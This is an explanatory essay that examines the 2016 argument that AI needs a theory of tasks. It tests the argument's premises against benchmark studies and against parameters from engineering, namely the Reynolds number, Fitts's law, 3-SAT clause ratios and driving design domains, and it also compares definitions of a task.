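# Can the concept of a task ground a theory of AI evaluation?

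## The argument that AI lacks a theory of its tasks

A task theory, in artificial intelligence (AI), would be a general account of the properties of tasks. People who test AI systems could use it to compare tasks, vary them, take them apart and build new ones. A group of researchers, most of them at Reykjavik University, proposed the idea in 2016 at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a wide range of tasks, including many its designers did not foresee. They said that no such theory existed yet.

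*Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016) contrasts AI with aeronautics. Its example is a new aeroplane that must carry 300 passengers across the Atlantic within 8 hours. Engineers use physics to turn that task into initial design requirements. They then simulate the design, varying the wind speed, air pressure, runway length or angle of descent, to see how it performs both in comfortable conditions and at the limits of what it should withstand. They can interpret the results because they know how a change in wind speed affects an aircraft. Once the plane is in service, the same knowledge helps its operator decide whether to send it on a particular flight, given the weather, distance and cargo. The group held that AI researchers can do none of this with the tasks they set.

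Researchers mostly have benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. A system gets a point when its answer exactly matches the correct one, and the total is meant to represent its ability at multi-step mathematical reasoning. The total is reported without values for the properties of the problems, which would be the equivalent of a wind speed.

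In the 2016 paper, a *task* is a problem assigned to an agent, and the assignment includes how someone communicates it, whether as a full description at the start, with hints, or only through rewards along the way. Other researchers define the boundary differently. The *environment* is the part of the world relevant to the task, including its variables and the rules by which they change. Together, the task and environment make a *task-environment*. The agent has a *controller*, which is the AI system proper, and a *body*, which consists of the sensors and actuators that link the controller to the world. *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, a companion paper from the same year by Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, defines the controller as whatever changes when the system learns, such as its memories, skills and ways of reasoning, and the mechanisms that drive those changes.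 The body can be virtual. For a language model that works on a computer, it would be the channel that carries text in and out, plus any software tools the model can operate.

### The premises

The paper does not number the steps of its argument, but they come to roughly this:

1. Engineers evaluate a design by varying parameters whose effects they understand.
2. AI researchers have no understanding of their tasks of comparable standing, and choose tasks case by case.
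3. They therefore cannot relate a system's score on one task to its score on a different one.
4. A single standard test for all AI systems would not help, because it is either impossible or soon obsolete.
5. So AI needs a general theory of tasks.

This is a picture of AI in 2016. The paper mentions board games and question answering as tasks then in use, and says that every test of whether a machine was truly intelligent had so far come out negative. *FraMoTEC* (Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues, 2016), which describes the group's prototype software, also says that fully general systems did not exist yet.

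General systems now exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specialised function, and lists dozens of them. In a March 2025 study of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text conversation, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Erika Johnson, who reports that figure for the University of California, also describes four academics at its San Diego campus who argue that current language models already amount to artificial general intelligence. Testing has grown too. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found 190 benchmarks in 61 documents that model developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. The 60 benchmarks it analysed range from a few test items to hundreds of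 thousands. How well do the argument's premises hold up in these conditions?

Premise 1 is an empirical claim about how engineers work. It would be false if engineers relied mainly on trial and error, or on varying conditions they do not understand. The paper supports it with only one worked case, the aircraft, which seems enough to show that the practice exists but not what makes it possible.

Premise 2 is also empirical, and a single general theory of tasks that evaluators actually use would refute it. The paper concedes two partial exceptions. Researchers in automated planning break tasks into hierarchies of subtasks, but almost always by hand. Some evaluation specialists analyse tasks, but only for complexity and difficulty. The phrase "comparable standing" is a conceptual weak point, because no one can judge that AI's parameters fall short without first specifying what standing a parameter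 needs.

The best recent evidence on whether benchmark makers choose tasks case by case is mixed. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks, 27.0% relied in part on convenience sampling (using datasets that happened to be at hand), and only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined space of tasks. But 55.2% did some targeted sampling, in which the makers define a space of tasks and pick from it deliberately, so "ad hoc" is too harsh a description of about half the field. Still, a task space defined for one benchmark relates that benchmark's items only to each other. The review also shows how reusing data can go wrong. Benchmarks that take questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator, inherit its small numbers, so their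 makers have not chosen the value of one task parameter, the size of the numbers. A good score on these questions does not predict performance on questions with larger numbers.

Premise 3 is the one in most trouble. Taken literally it is an empirical claim, and any method that puts scores from different tasks on a common scale refutes it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, have such a method. They assume that each AI model has one capability number, *C*, and each benchmark one difficulty number, *D*, and that the model's score on the benchmark is

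score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and α sets how steeply the benchmark's scores climb. When *C* equals *D*, the predicted score is 50%. They fitted this equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the ranking that came out broadly matched what people who use the models would expect. No theory of tasks went into it.

The method needs overlapping results, so the researchers dropped every model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. It also assumes that a single number captures capability, which they say is "of course not the case". Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. A more important limitation for the 2016 argument is that the method infers a benchmark's difficulty, *D*, from which models did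 well on it. Evaluators therefore cannot use *D* to explain what makes the problems hard or to work out the difficulty of a task that no system has tried. A weaker version of premise 3 still holds, because evaluators can relate scores to each other but cannot yet do so through the properties of the tasks.

Premise 4 makes two claims. The first is that no single test could serve all AI systems. This claim is largely conceptual and rests on how much the systems differ. There is hardly any question that both an image classifier and a walking robot could answer. Bieger and colleagues call the search for a single test, or even a standard battery of tests, "futile". They would be wrong if there were a battery that every kind of system could take and that distinguished between them. Language models already have something close to this, because they all read and write text, and developers routinely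 report scores on the same benchmarks. The claim seems stronger for AI systems as a whole than for language models, which now attract most of the testing.

The second claim, obsolescence, is empirical. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed. By their index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% for benchmarks under two years old and 54.5% for those over five years, a difference that was not statistically significant. A few expert-curated benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the top models after long exposure. Many standard tests do become obsolete quickly, but this is not inevitable. Thórisson and colleagues also worried that a standard battery would push developers to build systems specialised for its contents.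 This worry has some support. Akhtar and colleagues relay OpenAI's finding that scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect whether a model was trained on the relevant code repositories, and less its general ability to program.

The remaining step, from the premises to the conclusion, is conceptual and has a gap. Even if all four premises hold, AI "needs" a theory of tasks only if one is possible and nothing simpler would do. Aeronautics inherited its theory from physics, but the tasks people give to AI may have no comparable common basis, in which case the need could be real and still go unmet. However, the statistical approach has not solved the problem of predicting how a system will perform in conditions outside the test, which the aircraft engineer's method does well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which results on pre-release tests do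 not reliably predict a system's real-world usefulness or risk, and often seem to overstate its usefulness, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. A theory that identified which omitted properties matter would be useful.

### What the theory should do

A year earlier, in *Towards Flexible Task Environments for Comprehensive Evaluation of Artificial Intelligent Systems* (2015), Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues had asked for something more modest, a software framework for building tests. They complained that most evaluations yield a single score, which gives little insight into strengths and weaknesses. They wanted evaluators to be able to combine, divide, scale and tune task-environments with predictable effects, generate them automatically from a specification, and analyse them for features such as complexity and similarity.

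They listed eleven properties that such a framework should support. Seven describe how the world behaves: whether it involves chance, whether it changes while the agent deliberates, whether its quantities vary smoothly or in jumps, whether events can happen at any moment or only in turns, whether they recur in cycles, whether several chains of cause and effect run at once, and whether the agent can return to an earlier state and try again. Two more are how much the agent can observe and how much it can control. The last two are the number of other agents present and whether an evaluator can repeat the whole thing exactly.

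In their small example, an agent starts at position (4, 10) on a flat grid and must reach a goal at (3, 3), moving at most one step along each axis at a time. It receives a reward of 10 on arrival and −1 at every step before that. Changing one line of the description sets the goal's horizontal position to 4 + 3 sin *t*, so the goal swings back and forth with time and the world becomes dynamic and periodic. Two other edits make the task less observable by letting the agent see its own position only after a delay of one step and the goal only at every other step. With the same few building blocks, the group had made tasks about as complex as the video games Pong and Pac-Man. However, the paper reports no system's performance on any of the variants, so "predictable effects" has to mean effects on the task-environment. The paper gives no evidence on whether the effects on a learner would be equally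 predictable.

The 2016 paper uses this wish list to argue for a theory of tasks, and describes three main uses for one. Testers could vary a task's size or complexity without changing its nature, and could profile abilities such as carrying over training from one task to the next. Teachers could build simplified versions of a task's parts and present those to a learning system before the whole. Designers, who at present rely on intuition that they find hard to put into words, could look up which existing systems do well at similar tasks, and could estimate time and resource use before building anything. It also mentions a fourth use, by the AI system itself, in deciding which subtask to take on next. The case from design has probably aged worst, because developers of general-purpose systems train them on very large and varied datasets without relying on a theory of tasks.

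To serve these uses, the theory must meet six requirements. Going to a shop for bread, which the authors mention as a task that only seems simple, can illustrate all six.

1. *Comparison* of similar and dissimilar tasks. The theory should express in common terms how buying bread resembles collecting a parcel, and how it differs from washing the dishes.
2. *Abstraction and concretisation*. A user should be able to strip the errand down to "fetch an object from a known place", then fill the pattern in again with a library book.
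3. *Estimation* of time, energy, the cost of errors and other resources. How long is the walk, and what does a wrong turning cost?
4. *Characterisation of complexity* by quantitative measures. For example, can the shopper see from home whether the shop is open, how soon does a mistake come to light, and how detailed were the instructions?
5. *Decomposition* into subtasks and finally into atomic actions: leave the house, find the shelf, pay, walk back, each of them a series of single movements.
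6. *Construction* of new tasks by combination, by variation or from a specification. One could add a letter to post, move the shop a mile further off, or order up "an errand with three stops and a closing time".

Most of these depend on each other. Construction, for instance, requires decomposition to supply the parts and comparison to check that a variant is still close to the original.

### Why physical tasks, and why no controller

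The authors start from tasks in the physical world for a practical reason. Researchers disagree about which components make a system intelligent, so a theory of intelligence has no agreed starting point, but tasks and environments have features that anyone can measure and that much older sciences already describe. Every real action also takes some time and energy, and the authors say that leaving these out of a task's description amounts to assuming they are unlimited. They add that everything worthwhile an AI system does eventually results in physical events. They use "physical" broadly, in contrast to "mental", and include simulations of real tasks. The group later sketched a formal model on this basis.

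That last point does not help much with a problem from GSM8K. The difficulty of a word problem has little to do with its physical form as characters on a screen, and almost all the time and energy used to answer it are spent inside the controller. Much of what evaluators now test in language models is of this sort, far from where the programme starts.

They leave the controller out of the task description. When an agent performs a task, the task, the environment and the agent can all change at once, since the agent's memory and goals shift as it works. To learn about one of these, an evaluator has to hold the others steady or account for their variation, and assumptions about the agent in the task description would spoil the comparison. This matters especially in AI because controllers vary so widely. Engineers can shrink a machine's memory or replace the way it processes information, which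 people cannot do to themselves. The agent's body, however, is included in the task-environment. Thorarensen and colleagues explain that this lets an evaluator state physical limits without knowing anything about the controller's abilities. For example, if a car cannot cover the distance in the time allowed, no driver can complete the task.

Thórisson and colleagues accept that this choice limits their theory. They write that a full evaluation would also need theories of agents, learning and teaching, which a theory of tasks does not supply. Their aeronautical engineer is better placed, because the same physics describes the wind and the wing. With a theory that leaves out the controller's internal workings, an evaluator can establish that one variant of a task allows less time than another, or hides more information, but would still have to run a given AI system to find out how much worse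 it does on that variant.

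## What makes a test parameter work in engineering

The 2016 argument depends on engineers being able to vary conditions whose effects they understand. Its main example, wind speed, is not enough on its own. A wind of 20 metres per second is a different test for an airliner, a glider and a half-metre model of either. To apply a result at that speed from one to another, an engineer must also account for size, air density and viscosity, which aerodynamicists do with the Reynolds number. Parameters with a similar role exist in the study of hand movements, in computational logic and in the testing of driverless cars, where testers have much less physics to rely on.

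### The Reynolds number

Moving air acts on a wing partly through its inertia and partly through its viscosity, or stickiness. The Reynolds number is the ratio of the two effects:

Re = ρ*vL*/μ,

where ρ is the density of the air, *v* its speed, μ its viscosity, and *L* a length that represents the size of the object. For a wing, *L* is usually the chord, the distance from the front edge to the back. The units cancel, so Re is a pure number.

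Embry-Riddle's *Dynamic Similarity*, a chapter of an aeronautics textbook, derives the ratio from the equation of fluid motion. Suppose one expresses every speed as a multiple of *v* and every length as a multiple of *L*. For a fluid of constant density, the equation becomes

D*U*/D*t* = −∇*p* + (1/Re)∇²*U*,

where *U* is the rescaled velocity and *p* the rescaled pressure. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of air. The right side is the push of pressure plus the drag of viscosity. Density, speed, size and viscosity no longer appear separately, so two wings of the same shape, at the same angle to the wind, have the same pattern of flow whenever their Reynolds numbers agree. At higher speeds the air also compresses, and a second ratio has to agree as well. This is the Mach number, *M* = *v*/*a*, where *a* is the speed of sound.

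In one of the chapter's exercises, a wing section with a chord of 1 metre meets a flow of 210 metres per second. Another, half the size, meets a flow of 140 metres per second in a denser gas with a lower speed of sound. Both cases nevertheless have a Reynolds number of 14 million and a Mach number of 0.7, so an engineer who measures the lift coefficient (the lift after scaling for size, speed and density) on the small section also knows it for the large one.

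Matching both the Reynolds number (Re) and the Mach number is hard with a scale model. A 1:10 model in the same air has a tenth of the length, with density and viscosity unchanged, so the tester needs ten times the speed to keep Re constant. For a light aircraft that cruises at 50 metres per second, or about Mach 0.15, that means testing at 500 metres per second, or about Mach 1.5, which creates shock waves that do not form on the real aircraft. In Embry-Riddle's example, a 1:7 model of such an aircraft would need to be tested at Mach 1.1. Testing it at the real aircraft's speed instead would reduce Re from about 5.1 million to 0.7 million. The tester cannot ignore the Mach number either. NASA calls it "completely incorrect" to measure drag at 200 miles per hour and apply the result at twice the speed of sound.

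A small model can reach a high Reynolds number at a modest speed if the air is compressed, which raises its density, or cooled, which raises its density and lowers its viscosity. In an ordinary tunnel, changing the speed alters the Reynolds number, the Mach number and the bending of the model under load all at once. Kilgore, Adcock and Ray explain in *Simulation of Flight Test Conditions in the Langley Pilot Transonic Cryogenic Tunnel* that a cooled tunnel also lets its operators separate these three effects, because they can vary temperature independently of pressure and Mach number.

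Such tunnels are expensive. *Wind Tunnel*, an article in the amateur aircraft-building magazine Kitplanes, reports that engineers testing high-speed aircraft in ordinary tunnels usually match the Mach number and correct for the Reynolds number afterwards, because long experience has shown that this is the easier correction. The correction can still be wrong. On the C-141, an American military transport, shock waves on the wing sat as much as 20% of the chord farther back in flight than wind-tunnel tests had indicated. Investigators found that wing flexing explained little of the difference and came to suspect the tests' low Reynolds number.

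Even in aeronautics, engineers' understanding is incomplete. Payne, Bosetti and colleagues describe in *Progress in Flaps Down Flight Reynolds Number Testing Techniques at the NTF* how Boeing tested its airliners' wings in their take-off and landing settings. For the 707 and 727, it tested almost entirely at Reynolds numbers of 1 to 2 million. For the 787, it did nearly all the development work at about 6 million and added a check at about 24 million, the value in flight. Engineers were still asking, "How much Reynolds number is enough?" They had no firm answer, but they knew which number to change and that raising it made for a safer test.

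### Fitts's law

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Fitts measured how quickly people can move a hand to a target. The modern form of Fitts's law gives each target an *index of difficulty*,

ID = log₂(*D*/*W* + 1),

where *D* is the distance to the target and *W* its width. A target 16 millimetres wide at a distance of 240 millimetres has a ratio of 15. Adding 1 gives 16, which is 2⁴, so the index is 4 bits. Halving the width or doubling the distance raises it to almost 5. Despite its name, the index describes only the target. The time a person needs is a separate measurement, and the law says that it rises in a straight line with the index:

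movement time = *a* + *b* × ID,

where *a* and *b* are constants that the experimenter fits to the data.

*Fitts' Law* (MacKenzie, 2018) reprints the original results. Sixteen people tapped a light stylus back and forth between two plates as fast as they could, with four distances from 2 to 16 inches and four widths from a quarter of an inch to 2 inches. Their average time per movement ranged from 180 to 731 milliseconds, and a straight line accounted for 96.6% of the variation. In the four cases where the distance was eight times the width, the distance grew from 2 inches to 16, but the average times were 392, 372, 357 and 388 milliseconds. As in the wind tunnel, results carry over from one case to another when the relevant ratio is the same.

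Fitts's law has a looser foundation than the Reynolds number. Fitts based it on an analogy with a formula for how much information a noisy channel can carry, treating distance as the signal and target width as the noise. The main support for the equation is its fit to the data, rather than the analogy. Fitts's original term, log₂(2*D*/*W*), relies on an approximation that holds only when the distance is large relative to the width, and the times for the easiest targets deviated from the fitted line. The modern formula, together with a correction for accuracy, brings the fit on the same data to 98.8%.

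Designers use the law to compare pointing devices. ISO 9241-411, an international standard, describes a test in which a participant selects targets spaced evenly around a circle, crossing from one side to the other. The tester divides the index of difficulty by the average movement time to get the *throughput*, in bits per second. *ISO 9241-9 evaluation of video game controllers* (Natapov, Castellucci and MacKenzie, 2009) reports a test of this kind, run with 15 people under an earlier standard. The mouse reached 3.78 bits per second, and Nintendo's Wii Remote, which the player points at the screen, reached 2.59. Throughput for a controller with a thumb stick was 60.8% lower than for the mouse. At those rates, the 4-bit target would take about 1.1 seconds with the mouse, 1.5 with the Wii Remote and 2.7 with the thumb stick.

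Throughput is useful because it hardly depends on the targets. In Fitts's experiment it averaged 10.1 bits per second, with a standard deviation of only 1.3, although the hardest target had an index of difficulty seven times that of the easiest. Two laboratories can therefore use different targets and still compare their devices. Thórisson and colleagues wanted to make this kind of comparison possible for AI systems and tasks. However, such comparisons require consistent methods. In *Towards a Standard for Pointing Device Evaluation*, Soukoreff and MacKenzie reviewed 27 years of such research and made seven recommendations, partly to make results from different studies more comparable.

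People who rush miss more often, but their faster times make them look better than they should. Testers correct for this by replacing the target's width with an *effective width*, which is 4.133 times the standard deviation of the points the participant hit. (If the hits follow a normal distribution, 96% of them fall within that width.) The corrected index therefore depends partly on the performer as well as on the task. A designer can predict movement times from the targets alone, but needs the participants' hits to compare devices fairly. The law covers only rapid, aimed movements, and its predictions get worse when people slow down to be accurate.

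### The ratio of clauses to variables

A 3-SAT problem is a set of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. Each condition, called a clause, lists three alternatives, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". A program called a solver must find values for the variables that satisfy every clause, or show that none exist. To make a random 3-SAT problem, one picks three variables at random for each clause and tosses a coin for each variable to decide whether the clause lists it as true or false.

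The test parameter is the number of clauses divided by the number of variables. When the ratio is low, many assignments of values work, and a solver soon finds one. When it is very high, almost any partial assignment runs into a contradiction, so the solver can soon give up. The hard problems lie in between. A short calculation shows roughly where. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ possible assignments, and each random clause rules out one-eighth of them. With *r* clauses per variable, the expected number of solutions is

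2ⁿ × (7/8)ʳⁿ,

which falls below 1 once *r* exceeds ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. The true threshold is lower, because a few problems with a great many solutions pull up the average. *Targeting Clause Type Distributions* (2026) puts it at about 4.262. Below this ratio, large random problems almost always have a solution, and above it they almost never do.

The work a solver must do peaks near the same place. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) plots the curve for MiniSat, a standard solver, on problems with 75 variables. As clauses are added, the median number of guesses that MiniSat makes about variables' values rises until there are about 4.26 clauses per variable, or about 320 in total, and then falls. Adding clauses past that point therefore tends to make problems easier for the solver. According to *The Satisfiability Threshold for a Seemingly Intractable Random Constraint Satisfaction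 Problem* (2012), solver developers study random problems near the threshold to test and improve their programs.

Practical problems are often easier than the random problems at the peak. Engineers translate tasks such as checking hardware and software, planning and circuit design into satisfiability problems. *The Satisfiability Threshold for Non-Uniform Random 2-SAT* (2019) notes that modern solvers handle these efficiently, which suggests that they have some helpful structure. For example, in a formula that describes a circuit, fixing the inputs of one component forces its output, which may force the output of the next, so a single guess can settle many variables. The threshold describes randomly drawn problems, which hardly ever have this much structure.

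*Community structure*, in which variables form clusters and mostly share clauses within their own cluster, is one candidate for a second parameter to capture the helpful structure, but it is not enough to make a problem easy. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proves that random problems with good community structure can still be hard on average for the main family of modern solvers.

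The ratio can also mislead because two problems with the same size and the same ratio of clauses to variables can differ greatly in how much work a particular solver must do. *Targeting Clause Type Distributions* built problems around a hidden solution and varied how many of the alternatives in each clause that solution satisfied. For some of the resulting mixtures of clauses, WalkSAT, a solver that starts from random values and changes them one at a time, could not solve any of 100 problems in 100 attempts at each. The borders between easy and hard mixtures were quite sharp.

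### Operational design domains

Driverless cars are the case closest to AI evaluation, because the systems under test contain AI. An *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving system's makers intend it to drive safely. For example, a maker might declare that its system is for motorways in daylight with no more than light rain. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a common vocabulary for such declarations. It sorts conditions into scenery (such as road types, lane markings, junctions and roundabouts), environmental conditions (such as wind, rain, snow, dust, light and radio connections) and dynamic elements (the other road users and the vehicle itself). The standard applies mainly to systems that drive themselves only in limited conditions; a car that could drive anywhere would have an unlimited ODD.

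To build scenarios, testers first analyse the ODD to produce a set of test situations, then add the behaviour of other road users and the events that trigger it, such as a car braking ahead. They also classify each scenario as inside the ODD, outside it or on its boundary. Scenarios outside the ODD matter because the system should not switch on in conditions it cannot handle, and should carry out a fallback manoeuvre if it drives into them. Finally, testers compare the full set of scenarios with the ODD to look for gaps. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes the ODD as a filter that narrows an enormous space of possible scenarios to the relevant ones. The idea has spread to shipping. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) reports a proposal for a ship's "operational envelope"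 that also covers what the human operators can do.

But an ODD gives no law that connects its conditions to performance. Rainfall is one of those conditions, but no equation leads from millimetres of rain per hour to the chance that a system will miss a pedestrian. Makers have to test each system to find out, and the answer for one set of cameras and neural networks may not hold for another. ISO also acknowledges that in practice no ODD definition will cover everything that can occur where the vehicle drives.

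Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, points out that a list of conditions also fails to show how often each one occurs. The report gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Both have worked correctly, but the relevant figure for a customer in Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, is 90.7%. Wiesbrock therefore proposes attaching probabilities to the conditions in an ODD, including dependencies such as that of temperature on season, and drawing test cases from the result. The example also shows that a parameter can be useful without any law behind it, since a tester who knows the accuracy for each animal can recalculate the total for a country with a different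 ratio of cats to dogs, which is impossible from the 94% alone.

### Five conditions

The cases suggest five conditions a parameter should meet for testers to rely on it as aeronautical engineers rely on the Reynolds number.

1. *The tester can measure it without running the system under test.* Otherwise it cannot help to predict how a system will do on a task that no system has tried. The benchmark difficulties that Ho and colleagues infer from AI models' scores fail this condition.
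2. *The tester can set it separately from other parameters.* If speed and compressibility always change together, no experiment can show which of them caused a loss of lift.
3. *Its relation to performance is known*, whether from theory or from measurement. The relation does not have to be a straight line, or even to run in one direction, as the peak in random 3-SAT shows.
4. *The relation holds across designs.* The constants may differ. Each shape of wing has its own lift curve, and each pointing device its own throughput, but the same kind of equation serves for all of them.
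5. *Its range of validity is stated*, so that a tester knows when to stop trusting it.

The four parameters meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| | Reynolds number | Fitts's index | Clauses per variable | ODD conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable without running the system | Yes | Yes, until the tester corrects for accuracy | Yes, by counting | Mostly |
| Separately settable | Yes, in special tunnels | Yes | Yes, in random problems | In simulation, but only partly on real roads |
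| Known relation to performance | Yes, from theory and measurement | Yes, from measurement | Yes, for random problems | No |
| Holds across designs | Yes, with a new curve for each shape | Yes, with new constants for each device | For one large family of solvers | No |
| Stated range of validity | Yes, though engineers debate how far to extrapolate | Yes, rapid aimed movements | Yes, random problems | Only for the system, as there is no law to limit |

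The ODD's entry in the last row needs explaining because the ODD is itself a statement of range. It covers the conditions in which the makers vouch for one particular system, whereas the range of Fitts's law is where an equation works, whatever the device. A tester can use the equation to estimate results for an untried target, but can use the ODD only to check whether the makers meant to cover a new situation.

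On this evidence, the first premise of the 2016 argument is broadly true but slightly overstated. Engineers vary parameters whose effects they understand when they have them, but in fields that lack such parameters, such as driverless cars, they still list conditions and test against the list.

### Does the analogy misdescribe engineering?

One can accept all of this and still think that engineering offers no model for a theory of tasks. Aerodynamics is a theory of air and the objects that move through it. The length in the Reynolds number is the wing's chord, so the parameter already contains a fact about the artifact. The theory does not cover "carrying 300 passengers across the Atlantic" as such, only the weights, speeds and distances that engineers derive from it. On this view, a theory of tasks that leaves out the AI system would omit the artifact, which aerodynamics studies, and try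 to explain the task, which aerodynamics does not.

Engineers also use methods that need less theory. They standardise results, add safety margins and learn from products in use. National Test Pilot School's *Aerodynamics for Flight Test* (2021) explains that testers cannot reproduce the weather of a given flight at will, so they relate their results to an agreed "standard atmosphere". Airworthiness rules for large aircraft generally require a structure to withstand one and a half times the greatest load its designers expect in service.

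In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which depend heavily on this last method. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the maker's safety management system, its documented case that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicle is on the road. If regulators can approve a driverless car on this basis, AI evaluators may also be able to manage without a theory.

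The objection about margins and experience is easier to answer, because both methods depend on parameters. A margin of one and a half is a multiple of a load that engineers can calculate. A standard atmosphere is useful because they know how to convert a result from a hot day or a high airfield to the standard conditions. Service experience also has to carry over to new conditions. A good record on dry motorways is little evidence of how a car will perform in snow, and a company can tell which conditions its record covers only if it has recorded the conditions of each trip. The new driving rules still require testing. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that makers must show through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads that their systems drive at least as well as a competent human, and that the test environments must meet strict credibility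 criteria.

Fitts's law is the best answer to the point about artifacts. Its index of difficulty depends only on the distance to a target and the target's width. Researchers did not need a theory of trackballs or thumb sticks to discover that the same equation describes both. The ratio of clauses to variables in a satisfiability problem is also independent of the solver. So a parameter that describes only the task can predict performance, at least within a narrow family of tasks.

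The objection still partly holds, because whenever a relation holds across designs, the designs share something that explains it. The air around every wing obeys the same equations. The same kind of human arm moves the mouse, the stylus and the thumb stick. For 3-SAT, the explanation has even been proved. Solvers of MiniSat's family learn a new clause from each dead end, and when such a solver shows that a problem has no solution, its steps amount to a proof by *resolution*, a rule that combines two clauses into a third. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* cites the known result that, over a certain range of ratios, random problems without a solution almost always require exponentially long resolution proofs. No solver in the family can be fast on those problems, however it is tuned. The result does not apply to WalkSAT, which does not search by resolution.

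A known relation between a task parameter and performance holds only to the extent that the performers are alike. AI controllers probably differ from one another much more than human arms do, so a parameter that works for one family of AI systems may have to be tested again for the next family.

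## What counts as a task

A tester who wants to vary one property of a task has to know which changes would make it a different task. Moving a goal a little further away presumably would not, but switching off gravity might. This depends on what a task is, and researchers define the term in several incompatible ways.

### Goals, bodies and deadlines

Thórisson and colleagues define a task in terms of states of the world. An *atomic problem* has an initial state, goal states that the agent should reach and failure states that it should avoid. In washing-up, these might be dirty plates in the sink, clean plates in the rack and a broken plate. Goals usually specify only a few variables, within error bounds. Atomic problems can be combined into compound ones using "and", "or" and "not". A solution is a sequence of actions that takes the world through all the goal states and none of the failure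 states. A problem becomes a task when someone assigns it to an agent.

The group also treats achieving a state and maintaining one as the same kind of task, though they are often kept apart. Detecting any result takes time, so every goal state has to last for a while. The two then differ only in how long the state must last, which an evaluator could set.

In 2021, Belenchia, in *Towards a Theory of Causally Grounded Tasks*, a master's thesis that Thórisson co-supervised, expanded the definition into a list of eight components:

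task = ⟨initial states, top-level goals, sub-goals, constraints, body, start time, stop time, instructions⟩.

Critics of the thesis objected that it did not make clear how a task differs from a computer-solvable "problem" in computer science. If "task" is only a new name, a theory of tasks may add little to the existing theory of computational problems. Belenchia replied that a task is a problem assigned to an agent with its variables filled in, including when the agent may start and how long it may take. That is enough to distinguish the two terms. For example, sorting 10,000 invoices by Friday with one robotic arm becomes a different task if the deadline or the arm changes, though the problem is still sorting. The reply works less well for the instructions. An evaluator can state a deadline without knowing which agent will do the work, but how much a hint helps depends on what the agent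 already knows, which the theory is supposed to leave out.

Recent benchmarks for AI agents, which act through software tools over many steps, use a shorter list. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, write a task as

τ = (*q*, *E*, *V*),

where *q* is a query in ordinary language, *E* is the environment and *V* is an acceptance check that returns success or failure. In their opening example, the query asks for one e-mail icon on a home page to match another, and the environment is the website's files. Other benchmark makers add components as they need them. A task in *VibeLifeBench* (2026) also has a timeline of events, a set of services that the agent may use, and a persona with preferences. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), which tests agents in the video game Minecraft, adds a stimulus, such as pressing a button, that sets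 off whatever the agent has built so that a program can check how it behaves.

Under these definitions, an agent has done the task if the check passes, so a faulty check changes the task. Some benchmark makers therefore test their checks. *CraftBench-UE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents in the Unreal game engine, verifies for each task that at least one reference solution passes and that the untouched starting project fails. The 100 tasks of *CoworkerBench* (2026), set in a simulated organisation, come with 690 "forks", each of which departs from a reference run and must fail.

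### Losses, rewards and acceptable behaviour

In machine learning, a task is usually a mapping from inputs to outputs together with a *loss* ℓ, a number that measures how wrong an output is. A system *f* does the task well if the average of ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) over a distribution of pairs (*x*, *y*) is small. In GSM8K, for example, *x* is a word problem, *y* is its answer, and ℓ is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. Changing the required output changes the task. *Automatic Cognitive Task Generation for In-Situ Evaluation of Embodied Agents* (2026) gives the example of object detection, in which a system must label an object and draw a box around it. Without the box, the task is classification. This definition doesn't suit washing dishes well, because each movement changes what the agent sees next.

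Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, is designed for such sequences. A *Markov* reward function assigns a number to each step that depends only on that step and not on the earlier history. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Researchers often treat the reward function as the task itself. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate the two. On their account, a person first has a task in mind and then uses rewards to convey it to the agent, so one can ask which tasks rewards are able to convey.

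They give three accounts of the task the person has in mind. It could be a set of acceptable *policies*, where a policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. It could be a partial ordering of policies, for example into great, good and bad. Or it could be a partial ordering of *trajectories*, particular histories of states and actions. An ordering can rank failures as well as successes. For example, it can rank an agent that walks into a fire below one that never leaves the start, though neither reaches the goal.

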